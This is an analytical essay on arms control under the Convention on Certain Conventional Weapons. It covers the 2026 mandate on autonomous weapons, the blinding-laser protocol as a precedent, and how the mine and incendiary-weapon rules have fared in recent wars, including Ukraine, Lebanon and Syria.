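- On Friday afternoon the text on the screen proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. During the evening this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then the same thing without the presumption.
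- At about two on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the two o'clock version, and the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they were afraid of leaving with nothing, as a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. That fear gives a state with a veto most of its bargaining power. In 2011 the opponents of the cluster munitions protocol could reject it because they already had the Oslo treaty, but the supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had no alternative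 agreement.

### What the parties agreed to do

The parties instructed the Group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to these weapons and how states should implement them. The Group will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

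The Group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and the parties will hear about its progress at their meeting on 10–12 November. It has twenty days of meetings over two years. The seven states had wanted more than that for 2027 alone.

The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, because the Group now has to write the instrument itself and not just its elements. The change of verb may matter less than the headlines suggested. A committee that the General Assembly set up in 2019, on Russia's initiative, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime did produce a binding treaty. But that committee had been told to write a convention, and the Group has been told only to write an instrument.

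The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, was more hopeful. He said the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows states to regulate (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

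A government that dislikes binding rules can now avoid them at three points. It can object when the Group decides what to recommend, object again when the parties consider the recommendation in 2028, and decline to accept a protocol if one still emerges.

The last of these is puzzling, because a state that can stay out of a protocol seems to have little reason to block it. One explanation is that other countries' rules can still harm its interests. A widely accepted protocol could stigmatize a weapon, make allies reluctant to fight alongside an army that uses it, or contribute over time to customary law, which can bind states that never signed. In 2011 Israel denied that the Oslo treaty could be the basis for a customary rule, and told the treaty's members not to extend their obligations to others.

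If this explanation is right, governments expect treaties to have some effect even without inspectors or penalties. A delegation that thought the wording had no effect would have less reason to argue about it. But Russia may also have objected to gain leverage elsewhere, or because it opposes new limits on principle. Even a sincere fear of being bound is not evidence that a government would follow the rule in a war it was losing.

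### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The main argument for staying in the Convention is that the major military powers take part in it. Japan's government argued in 2024 that rules on autonomous weapons would be effective only if states made them by consensus and all the countries concerned, including those with advanced technology, took part. A treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would limit Japan's weapons but not those of these neighbours.

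The CCW's last new protocol dates from 2003. Since then, its parties have failed to agree on anti-vehicle mines and on cluster munitions, even though countries that made and used these weapons took part in both negotiations. Agreement among the major powers on autonomous weapons would be valuable, but this record gives little reason to expect it by 2028.

Some supporters of a treaty hope to use the CCW rule that lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol. By August 2026, 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, just over half, had declared themselves ready to negotiate. Some of them may not support calling a conference, since a government can be ready to negotiate without wanting to force one on Russia and the United States. Any text would probably still need consensus, so a single state could block it even after a majority had called the conference.

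Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to negotiate outside the Convention. One option is the General Assembly, which can open negotiations or adopt a treaty by majority vote. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty this way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. The other option is a separate process hosted by a willing state, as in Ottawa and Oslo.

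The first option is probably harder than the October vote of 163 to 5 suggests. Those 163 governments voted for negotiations inside the CCW, and the resolution did not commit them to a binding result. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots listed as supporting a binding instrument are a better guide to which states might join a separate treaty, and some of them might hesitate if their main ally or supplier opposed it.

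Critics could also object that the members of a separate treaty had given up only weapons they never wanted. That was not entirely true of cluster munitions. In 2006 the Cluster Munition Coalition, a campaign group, noted that two thirds of the states ready to negotiate had stocks of them. A similar comparison for autonomous weapons would require knowing how many of the 98 states are building or buying them.

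## The ban on blinding lasers and the dispute over it as a precedent

The CCW's parties banned blinding lasers in 1995 under the same consensus rule under which protocols on anti-vehicle mines and cluster munitions failed. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015), who reviewed nine attempts to ban weapons, from crossbows onwards, thinks this ban may be the most successful ever, with no recorded violations. Campaigners have held it up as a model for autonomous weapons. Whether it is one depends on whether armies have refrained from blinding each other with lasers because of the ban or because they had little use for the weapon.

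### What the protocol forbids and allows

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids parties to use laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. Blindness counts as permanent if it cannot be reversed or corrected and the victim's sight, measured with both eyes, is worse than 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision must be 20 feet away to see what most people can see from 200 feet.

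The ban protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), a gunner looking through a magnifying sight is in more danger, because the sight intensifies the beam and focuses it on the most sensitive part of the eye. But a laser designed to injure only people looking through such sights seems to fall outside the ban.

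The protocol leaves a good deal else legal:

- Parties may develop, make and store blinding lasers.
- They may use dazzlers, which are lasers meant to blind people temporarily.
- They may aim lasers at cameras, gunsights and other optical equipment, even if this blinds somebody as a side effect.
- They may use lasers that kill.

For any laser, they must take all feasible precautions against blinding people permanently, including by training their troops.

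Whether a laser is banned therefore depends largely on what its designers intended. An army that designed a laser to disable tank sights can blind the gunner behind the sight without breaking the ban. The working definition of autonomous weapons would be harder to evade in this way because it depends on what a system can do.

Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* describes a navy laser that shows how narrow the ban is. In 2014 the US Navy declared a $40 million laser on the USS Ponce ready to burn aircraft and small boats. The protocol would also have allowed the Navy to kill enemy sailors with it. But the admiral who headed the Navy's research said it would not point the laser directly at people. He reportedly cited a ban on all weapons that blind, but no such ban exists. If officers believe the law is stricter than it is, a narrow treaty could restrain them more than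 its text requires, though one admiral's mistake is weak evidence for this.

### How governments came to agree

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. It tried again with Switzerland at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer, recalls in the history *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states interested in the weapons objected, while most others thought such weapons were science fiction.

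The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts studied whether anyone was likely to mass-produce the weapons, what the beams would do to the eye, and how blindness compared with other battlefield wounds. The comparison mattered because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead. Human Rights Watch later replied that an army would probably shoot the people it had blinded, so the lasers would make killing easier.

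At the last meeting, the experts disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding lasers, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule and thought the CCW was the sensible place for it. Governments were harder to convince. Many officials accepted limits to protect civilians but doubted that the law should limit the harm done to enemy soldiers in battle.

The laser proposal got its chance because of the landmine crisis. Governments were planning the CCW's first review conference to tighten the mine rules, and Sweden pressed persistently until the agenda had room for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol on lasers. Only the United States delegation opposed having one at all.

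### The American change of position

That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a laser called the ZM-87 at an arms fair in the Philippines. Norinco claimed in its sales leaflet that the laser would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted laser that the Army said could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. Doswald-Beck thinks these two weapons helped the campaign because governments could no longer treat blinding lasers as a distant possibility.

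In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes. According to Doswald-Beck, this report, the press coverage and the ICRC's contacts with officials prompted a high-level review at the Pentagon. Fifty-one members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry, in July. On 31 August the Army approved a $16.8 million contract for fifty LCMS prototypes and some training units. The next day, Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations.

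The protocol that the conference adopted six weeks later uses almost the same phrase. Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry's wording was meant to protect every existing American programme. Army lawyers had already advised in 1994 that a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not affect the LCMS. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) reports that France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but the United States got its narrower version in a closed meeting.

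The United States therefore agreed to a rule it had already adopted as policy, which looks like a selection effect. But it had changed its policy partly because other governments and campaigners were pressing for a treaty. That pressure may have constrained the Pentagon before any treaty existed, and a comparison of American conduct before and after the signing would not show this. The United States did not accept the protocol until January 2009, so for more than thirteen years it was bound only by its own policy.

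### What became of the lasers

The Army reportedly cancelled the LCMS in the autumn of 1995, soon after awarding the contract. The protocol would probably have allowed the LCMS, since the Army described it as a weapon against optical equipment. If the negotiations helped to end the programme, they probably did so by making blinding lasers an embarrassment.

The programme also had ordinary military problems. The LCMS weighed 42 pounds, and the Army expected to buy about 2,500 of them at $85,000 to $100,000 each. Smoke and dust weaken a laser beam, and a laser can blind a sniper through his scope only if it is exactly in line with the scope. Human Rights Watch interviewed many people who worked on such lasers and concluded that the lasers had very limited military usefulness.

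Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, so it had a reason to play down what armies would lose. But General Jack Nix of the US had told a 1994 conference on battlefield lasers that the United States had spent hundreds of millions of dollars without fielding any, apart from two that were sent to the Gulf War and later taken apart. However, the Army was still planning a $275 million LCMS programme in 1995, so at least some of its officers must have thought the weapon worth having.

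China accepted the protocol in 1998. The protocol did not require it to stop making the ZM-87 or to destroy any it had, although production reportedly ended around 2000.

### Laser incidents in war and peace

When the protocol entered into force in July 1998, the ICRC said this was the first time since 1868 that governments had outlawed a weapon before its deployment on the battlefield (reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998)). But lasers had already injured soldiers' eyes. Ratnasabapathy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (1995) reports that a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier in Kuwait in 1991 while he was looking through a rangefinder. American military intelligence also thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. Mathews adds that some countries had begun producing lasers capable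 of blinding people before the ban.

None of this proves that an army used a weapon designed to blind, because an ordinary laser rangefinder can also damage an eye. But it does mean that the usual claim about the ban should be narrowed to say that there is no confirmed case of a state using a purpose-built blinding laser in war.

Since 1995, several governments have accused others of pointing lasers at their ships and aircraft. Some of the better-known incidents, together with American use of dazzlers in Iraq, which Crootof mentions, compare with the protocol as follows:

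| Incident | Reported effect | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 2003: North Korea reportedly aimed a laser, possibly a ZM-87, at two US Army helicopters | No serious injury | No, because North Korea is not a party |
| Iraq, 2006: US troops used dazzlers on drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints | Temporary blinding | No, because the effect was meant to be temporary and the United States had not yet accepted the protocol |
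| Djibouti, 2018: the United States accused China of aiming lasers at its aircraft | Minor eye injuries to two airmen | Probably not, because the two countries were at peace |
| Arafura Sea, 2022: Australia accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a patrol aircraft | No known injury | Probably not, for the same reason |
| South China Sea, 2023: the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of aiming a laser at one of its vessels | Temporary blindness among the crew | Probably not, for the same reason |

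China disputed the accusations against it. Even in a war, an accuser would have to show that the other side had designed its laser to blind people permanently, which would probably require the device itself or the design documents. No inspectors look for either, so the absence of recorded violations is weak evidence that states have obeyed the ban, although many permanently blinded soldiers would be hard to hide.

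### The case for the ban as a model

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic sent CCW delegates a memorandum, *Precedent for Preemption*. It argued that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons had raised the same five concerns. Critics said that both weapons offend the public conscience, endanger civilians, could spread to people who ignore the law, and have an uncertain legal status. Governments worried that a ban on either would obstruct useful technology.

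Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting expected blinding lasers to spread beyond rich countries within twenty or thirty years. A military that is ahead should therefore ask whether it would be better off if everyone had the weapon or if nobody did. This argument seems stronger for cheap autonomous drones than for the LCMS, which cost $85,000 apiece. But a military may still prefer to build the weapon if it expects to stay ahead or expects its enemies to cheat.

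The laser talks also show that governments can agree on a new rule without agreeing on what existing law prohibits. India and Sweden thought existing law already prohibited blinding lasers, Argentina thought the law had a gap that needed filling, and American military lawyers had concluded in 1988 that deliberate blinding was legal. All four countries eventually supported a protocol. Russia and the United States could therefore accept a new rule on autonomous weapons while still holding that existing law is enough, if they come to want one for other reasons.

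Governments protected useful technology by drafting the ban narrowly. Japan, the European Union and the United States all insisted on keeping lasers for uses such as guiding weapons and measuring distances. Armies still use such lasers, and surgeons use others to correct eyesight.

Human Rights Watch accepts that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", whereas autonomous weapons could transform it. It concludes that a ban on autonomous weapons is even more urgent. It may be right about the need for a ban, but the same difference makes a ban less likely, since governments would be giving up far more. In the memorandum, Human Rights Watch hoped that negotiations would begin after the review conference of December 2016 and produce a protocol within one or two years. Ten years later, the parties have still not agreed to negotiate a binding protocol.

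### Twelve factors, then and now

Crootof (2015) replied to the memorandum within weeks in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. She had identified eight traits that successful bans tend to share, and Sean Watts, another scholar of the law of war, had found seven factors that make a weapon easier to regulate. She combined these into a list of twelve and judged that only one, public campaigning, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. She considered the other eleven irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable.

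| A ban is likelier to succeed if… | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | Partly true: costly and awkward to use | False: they react faster than people and can work without a radio link |
| Other weapons can do the same job | True: dazzlers and ordinary weapons | Often false |
| The weapon is not novel | Partly true: a new device, but a familiar injury | Truer than in 2015 |
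| Rules already exist for similar weapons | Barely true: a 1989 US–Soviet agreement covered dangerous use in peacetime | False for specific treaties |
| It is unlikely to disrupt warfare or society | True | False |
| Armed forces have not yet adopted it | Mostly true: prototypes and limited production | False |
| It causes superfluous injury | True in the view of many governments | Depends on the warhead |
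| It is inherently indiscriminate | False | False for the class as a whole |
| It is notorious enough to arouse the public | True | True |
| States are committed to a ban | True, once the United States changed its position | True of many states, but not of several leading military powers |
| The ban is clear and narrow | True | Unsettled |
| Outsiders can identify violations | Only with difficulty | Only with great difficulty |

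Most of Crootof's judgements about autonomous weapons still hold. Armies had such weapons in 2015 and have more now, so they would find them harder to give up. Violations are also still difficult to detect. Crootof's example is the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun. Published reports conflicted on whether it needed a person's permission to fire, and nobody outside the operating army could be sure.

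Crootof's judgement about governments needs the most revision. Five states had reportedly called for a ban by May 2014, and nearly a hundred now support a binding instrument. But support has grown most among the countries whose weapons matter least. Crootof argues that a ban can hardly count as a success if the main producers and users refuse to join it, and several of them still oppose negotiations.

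Autonomous weapons are also less novel now, which has mixed effects on the prospects for a ban. Crootof thought that governments would hesitate to give up weapons whose possible uses they did not yet understand. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, similarly cited uncertainty about effectiveness as a particular reason states were unlikely to accept a specific ban in the immediate future. Governments now know more about what they would be giving up, but much of what they have learned is that the weapons are useful.

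There is also more agreement on a definition than in 2015, since the Group of Governmental Experts now has a working one. Crootof expected that a high threshold for autonomy would leave out weapons that armies already have, so governments could join a treaty without changing much, while a low threshold would cover weapons they consider necessary and discourage them from joining. She also repeats a paradox noted by the researcher Nicolas Marsh. If a machine must reason as well as a person to count as autonomous, it could presumably make ethical judgements, yet the main objection to such machines is that they cannot.

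Crootof's list calls for some caution because she drew the traits from nine cases and did not try to say how much each one matters, which so few cases could hardly show anyway. The laser ban was one of the nine, so it would be expected to fit. It succeeded even though blinding lasers are not indiscriminate and violations are hard to prove, so neither indiscriminate effects nor easily proven violations can be essential. A weapon's usefulness in battle is not decisive either, because Crootof counts the ban on chemical weapons among the more effective bans although those weapons have been useful in battle. She also defines a successful ban as one that governments adopt and that limits use, which combines the questions of who would join and who would obey.

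Crootof still favored regulating autonomous weapons, which she thought governments might do even though they would not prohibit them. She preferred a new framework convention with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation.

### Three campaigns compared

Rosert and Sauer asked why the campaign against autonomous weapons had achieved less than the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. They compared how campaigners described each weapon, whom they recruited and where they sought a treaty.

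Campaigners against blinding lasers had a simple message about an injury that everyone can imagine and many people dread. The ICRC relied mainly on expert evidence and did not try to shame governments publicly. The landmine campaign was much larger, with more than a thousand organisations. It showed photographs of victims, published lists of governments that opposed a ban, and cited studies that questioned the mines' military value. It then moved to the Ottawa process, where a two-thirds majority could decide.

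By May 2020 the campaign against autonomous weapons had 160 organisations in 66 countries, but it lacked some of these advantages. An autonomous weapon causes no characteristic injury, and there were no victims to photograph. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely controlled one. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the subject sound like science fiction, an association that had also held back the laser ban in the 1980s. The campaign's main legal argument, that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, could weaken as the technology improves.

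The comparison makes the one factor Crootof considers favourable less encouraging. The laser campaign was the least organised of the three, yet it won its treaty inside the CCW, so the amount of campaigning alone cannot explain much.

Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners emphasize human dignity more, ask for a duty of human control over weapons instead of a ban, and press the CCW to decide by majority vote. They also found that no government was willing to lead as Canada had on landmines, and that only 30 states favoured a ban. More governments now support a treaty and some have taken the lead, but the CCW's parties have not tried majority voting.

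Both of the earlier campaigns that Rosert and Sauer studied succeeded. Without a failed campaign for comparison, it is hard to know which shared features mattered, and Rosert and Sauer say they cannot rank those features. The study also examines how governments come to adopt a treaty, so it offers little evidence on whether armies would obey one.

### Obedience or lack of interest

Either the protocol's restraint on armies or their lack of interest in blinding lasers could explain why there has been no confirmed use. Suppose that three decades without confirmed use had a 95% chance of happening under each explanation. Someone who thought the two equally likely in 1995 should still think so today, and another decade without confirmed use would not help them decide.

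Both could be partly true. Blinding lasers' low military value may have made agreement easy in 1995, and the ban may then have discouraged armies from looking for better uses as lasers improved. Human Rights Watch suggests that stigma may explain why even states outside the protocol have not used the weapons, but low military value would explain this equally well.

Other kinds of evidence could separate the explanations:

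- **Internal records.** A document showing that commanders wanted a particular laser and that lawyers stopped it because of the protocol would be strong evidence of constraint. The Pentagon's papers on the LCMS would be a good place to start.
- **Costly design changes.** A dazzler that is safe at a distance can blind someone close to it. If an army paid for a device that cuts the power at short range, and gave the protocol as its reason, the rule would have changed what it bought. An army might also want this feature to protect its own troops.
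- **Similar armies under different rules.** If armies outside the protocol bought blinding lasers while comparable armies inside it did not, low value would be a poor explanation.
- **A war in which the weapon would clearly help.** Restraint would mean much more if soldiers were dying for lack of a blinding laser that their army could easily supply.

The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth have surveyed a wider range of treaties. One early case is discouraging. In 1899 governments banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas, which, like blinding lasers, no army had yet used on the battlefield. Both sides nevertheless used chemical weapons extensively in the First World War, as Crootof notes.

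Armies already use autonomous weapons and are buying more. If they stopped using them after a treaty banned them, low military value could not explain it, and the treaty would probably be the reason. But the value of autonomous weapons also makes blinding lasers a poor guide to whether armies would stop, since few commanders ever had to give up a laser they needed.

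## Mines and incendiary weapons in war

Armies had used mines and incendiary weapons for decades before the CCW restricted them, and most wanted to keep both, so they are a better test of the treaty than blinding lasers. But a burnt-out house or a mine in a field does not by itself show that a state broke the rules, because the state may never have accepted the relevant protocol, or the protocol may allow what it did.

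### What the mine rules require

The text that the ICRC reprints defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground and designed to explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". Amended Protocol II lets armies use anti-personnel mines, subject to conditions on detection, marking and how long they last.

Every anti-personnel mine must be detectable, and since 1997 manufacturers have had to build in the required signal, equivalent to that of eight grams of iron. Armies can still lay older plastic mines if they first attach something that gives the signal and is not easy to remove. Any mine made since the amended protocol took effect in December 1998 must also be marked with its country of origin, its month and year of production, and a serial or lot number.

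An army that lays long-lasting anti-personnel mines by hand must put them behind a fence or similar barrier, with visible warning signs and soldiers to keep civilians out. It must clear the mines before it leaves, unless another state's forces take over these duties. If an enemy attack drives the army out and makes it impossible to carry out the duties, they do not apply until it regains the area.

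An army delivers mines remotely when it fires them from artillery or rockets, or drops them from aircraft. Soldiers cannot fence off ground that the enemy holds, so the protocol requires anti-personnel mines delivered this way to stop working by themselves. The army must record roughly where the mines landed and warn civilians in advance, unless circumstances do not permit it. The rules for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines are weaker. These mines need a self-destruct or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and they do not have to be detectable.

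### The self-destruct standard applied to 10,000 mines

Suppose an army fires 10,000 anti-personnel mines across a road on 1 March, and all of them arm themselves. By 31 March, 30 days later, at most 1,000 of them (10%) may have failed to self-destruct. Each mine must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs down and leaves the mine unable to explode. By 29 June, 120 days after the mines were fired, at most 10 of them (one in a thousand) may still work.

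If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup must disable at least 990 of them, so it can fail on at most 10, or 1%. If a better timer leaves only 100 live mines, the backup can still fail on 10, which is now 10%.

Without either mechanism, nearly all 10,000 mines would still be live at the end of June, and many would stay live for years. The standard therefore removes almost all of the long-term danger, but it does much less for people who use the road in March. As many as 1,000 mines may stay live for much of the spring. The 990 mines that the backup disables still contain explosive, and a deminer who finds one has to treat it as live.

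The standard applies to how mines are "designed and constructed". If a batch failed more often than the standard allows after a winter in the mud, that would be evidence of a breach, but the army that used them could reply that the design was sound.

The United States already had self-destructing mines when it negotiated these rules, so it had to change relatively little to meet the standard. Armies with large stocks of older mines had to replace them, modify them or keep them behind fences.

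### Old stocks and the nine-year delay

When a state accepted the protocol, it could delay applying the detectability and self-destruct rules to its older mines for up to nine years from the protocol's entry into force. The last delays of that length ended in December 2007. In the meantime, the state had to use the old mines as little as it could, and its scattered mines had to have either a self-destruct or a self-deactivation feature that met the standard. China and Pakistan delayed both rules, and Ukraine delayed the self-destruct rule.

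India and Pakistan have since told the other parties that they made their older plastic mines detectable. If they did, this is some of the best evidence that the CCW has constrained anyone, because adding metal costs money and makes a mine easier for the enemy to find. But metal also helps an army recover mines from its own minefields, so the protocol may not have been their only reason.

China and Russia have reported destroying large numbers of old mines. This is weaker evidence because explosives deteriorate, and an army may have to dispose of old mines whether or not it has signed a treaty. All of these reports come from the governments themselves.

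The protocol does not stop anyone from making new mines. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual survey by a coalition of campaign groups, reports that India and Russia appear to be producing or developing anti-personnel mines. It lists no known active production in China or Pakistan, but neither has promised never to resume.

### Mines in Ukraine since 2022

Russia and Ukraine have both accepted Amended Protocol II, so their war is the most important test of it so far. ICBL-CMC describes the use of anti-personnel mines in the war as the most widespread in decades. Russian forces have used at least 13 types since February 2022. Factory markings show that some date from the Soviet era and that Russia made others as recently as 2021.

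Laying a large number of mines does not in itself breach the CCW. Russia never joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and the CCW allows it to lay as many detectable mines as it likes behind fences and signs. Investigators would therefore need to know whether Russian soldiers marked and guarded their minefields. If deminers find an unfenced minefield after a Russian retreat, Russia could say that fighting destroyed the fence, or that its troops had to leave before they could clear the mines. It is hard to believe that these excuses hold for every minefield along such a long front, but they could be true of any particular one.

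According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025), Russian forces modified commercial quadcopters to scatter anti-personnel mines in and around Kherson, killing dozens of civilians and injuring hundreds. A mine dropped from a drone almost certainly counts as remotely delivered, so it must meet the self-destruct standard. Even using a mine that meets that standard would be illegal if the operator aimed it at civilians or dropped it on a street with no military target. The number of civilian casualties makes a breach very likely, whichever mines the drones carried.

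Ukrainian forces have also been accused, in reports from 2022, of firing rockets that scattered PFM-1 mines in and around Izium while Russia occupied the city. The basic version of this small plastic mine has no self-destruct mechanism, although a later version does. If Ukrainian forces scattered the basic version, they breached the CCW protocol as well as the Ottawa Convention, to which Ukraine belongs. Ukraine told Ottawa Convention meetings in June 2024 and June 2025 that it was investigating possible use by its troops, and the investigation into Izium was still open late in 2025.

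In November and December 2024, the United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Both countries have accepted the CCW protocol, which permits transfers between its parties if the mines meet its standards. American officials said these mines would become harmless when their batteries ran down. Social media posts by soldiers suggest that Ukraine has since used anti-personnel mines more often, though ICBL-CMC could not determine the scale.

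Some newer Russian mines may be evidence that the rules had an effect. The POM-3, a scatterable mine that senses footsteps through the ground, reportedly has a self-destruct timer. Russia might have added the timer to comply with the protocol, but an attacking army also has a military reason to want one, because it may need to cross the same ground a few days later.

### Mine use in other wars

Elsewhere, states outside the protocol accounted for much of the recent use of mines by governments. Myanmar's army has used anti-personnel mines every year since the Landmine Monitor began in 1999. Iran has reportedly laid them along its borders with Afghanistan and Pakistan, and North Korea along its borders with South Korea and China. None of the three has joined the CCW, so their use of mines did not breach it.

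The casualty figures reflect these gaps in membership. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the latest Landmine Monitor recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025. Myanmar had 1,891 of these casualties and Syria had 1,602, so these two countries, both outside the CCW, accounted for just over half the total. Many of the Syrian victims were probably people returning home after the war, so Syria's figure is more a result of past fighting than of anything done in 2025.

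In a civil war on the territory of a party, Amended Protocol II formally binds every side, including armed groups that had no part in writing it. ICBL-CMC found that such groups had recently used anti-personnel mines in India, Pakistan, Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso, among other countries. Improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type. Groups that make their own mines are unlikely to test them against the protocol's self-destruct standard.

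In July 2025, after explosions injured several Thai soldiers, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying PMN-2 mines along their disputed border. Both countries belong to the Ottawa Convention, but Thailand has not joined the CCW, so the protocol would not have bound Cambodia in its relations with Thailand. Cambodia said the mines were old. A British mine expert who had worked in the country judged from photographs and video that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. He thought it implausible that floodwater had cleaned old mines and then neatly reburied them.

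### What counts as an incendiary weapon

Protocol III covers weapons "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. It excludes munitions whose incendiary effects are incidental, such as smoke shells, flares and tracer bullets. It also excludes some weapons that combine fire with blast, fragmentation or armour penetration, if the fire is designed for use against targets such as vehicles and buildings rather than people.

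The best-known weapon in this gap is white phosphorus, a chemical that ignites in air and burns at about 815°C. Human Rights Watch's *Uncontrolled Burn* (2026), written with a Harvard law clinic, explains that armies use it for smokescreens, illumination and signalling, to burn fuel and ammunition, and sometimes to drive people out of cover. Fragments left in a wound can deepen the burn, enter the bloodstream and cause organ failure. But most white phosphorus munitions are designed to make smoke or light, so the protocol does not clearly cover them, even though they can cause the same injuries whatever their intended purpose.

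The protocol also treats incendiary weapons differently depending on how they are delivered. An aircraft may not drop incendiary bombs on an ammunition depot in the middle of a town, but artillery may fire incendiary shells at it if the depot is clearly separated from the surrounding civilians and the gunners take all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch (2024) suggests that this difference may reflect concerns from the original negotiations that no longer apply. Drones make it look particularly odd, because a small drone that drops a burning charge through a particular window falls under the strict rule, while a rocket launcher that scatters fire over a whole block falls under the looser one.

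### White phosphorus in Gaza and Lebanon

Israel has accepted the CCW but not Protocol III, so its use of white phosphorus cannot breach the protocol. The general law against indiscriminate attacks still applies, and Human Rights Watch found the use illegal under that law.

Israeli forces used white phosphorus in Gaza in 2008–09 and again in 2023. The most detailed record of its use in southern Lebanon comes from Ahmad Baydoun, a researcher at TU Delft in the Netherlands, who collects photographs and videos and identifies where they were taken. His archive lists 286 individual munition bursts in 189 incidents between October 2023 and May 2026. For March to May 2026, he verified 22 incidents involving 33 munitions, and he could place 17 of these in four named towns. Human Rights Watch independently verified those 17 and another from 2025, but not the strikes in his archive from 2023 and 2024.

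On 3 March 2026, Israeli forces fired at least two white phosphorus shells that burst over houses in the southern Lebanese town of Yohmor. Human Rights Watch located eight images of the attack and its aftermath, some of which show workers putting out fires on roofs and in a car. According to Kurdistan24's *HRW Says Israel Used White Phosphorus Over Residential Area in Southern Lebanon*, the Israeli military had told residents at 5:27 that morning to leave, and it repeated the warning at 12:12. Human Rights Watch had not established whether any civilians were still there or whether anyone was hurt.

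Protocol III could have applied to the Yohmor attack only if Israel had accepted it and the protocol's definition of incendiary weapons had covered white phosphorus. Even then, the looser rule for artillery would have applied, so an investigator would have had to ask whether there was a military target and how far it was from the houses.

Criticism seems to have changed Israeli policy for a time, even without a binding rule, but the change did not last through a major war. In 2013, after years of criticism over Gaza, the Israeli military said it would phase out its white phosphorus smoke shells. Ten years later it was using white phosphorus in Gaza again.

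### Other incendiary attacks

Human Rights Watch has documented white phosphorus in at least eight armed conflicts and lists other reported uses since 2000. Some of these, together with reported use of purpose-built incendiary weapons, compare with Protocol III as follows:

| Reported use | Had the state accepted Protocol III? | How the use compares with the text |
|---|---|---|
| United States in Iraq, 2004: white phosphorus | Not until 2009 | Use by a non-party |
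| Ethiopia in Somalia, 2007: white phosphorus | No | Use by a non-party |
| US-led coalition in Iraq and Syria, 2017: white phosphorus | The United States had | Probably outside the definition |
| Syria under Bashar al-Assad: ground-launched incendiary weapons | No | Use by a non-party |
| Russia in Ukraine: incendiary rockets | Yes | A breach if aimed at civilians, or at a military target not clearly separated from them |
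| Ukraine, 2024: burning thermite dropped from drones | Yes | Permitted against trees that hide soldiers |

Human Rights Watch documented government forces' continuing use of ground-launched incendiary weapons in Syria. Syria had not accepted the protocol, but its ally Russia had. In June 2016, Russian state television showed what appeared to be incendiary bombs on a Russian aircraft at a base in Syria. Whether Russia broke the protocol would depend on where its pilots dropped such bombs and whether the protocol applied to a civil war in a country that had never joined it.

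The protocol binds both Russia and Ukraine. The incendiary rockets in the table are fired from truck-mounted Grad launchers, so the looser rule for ground-launched weapons applies to them. Both sides inherited Grad launchers from the Soviet Union, so a video of burning fragments falling on a town often does not show who fired the rockets.

Ukraine's use of thermite drones shows how much the protocol allows. In videos from September 2024, the drones pour molten metal along tree lines where Russian troops had dug in. This does not violate the protocol, which protects forests and other vegetation from incendiary attack except when soldiers are using them as cover. The protocol does not protect the soldiers themselves from incendiary weapons. The governments that sought a complete ban on these weapons in the 1970s would have considered that a failure.

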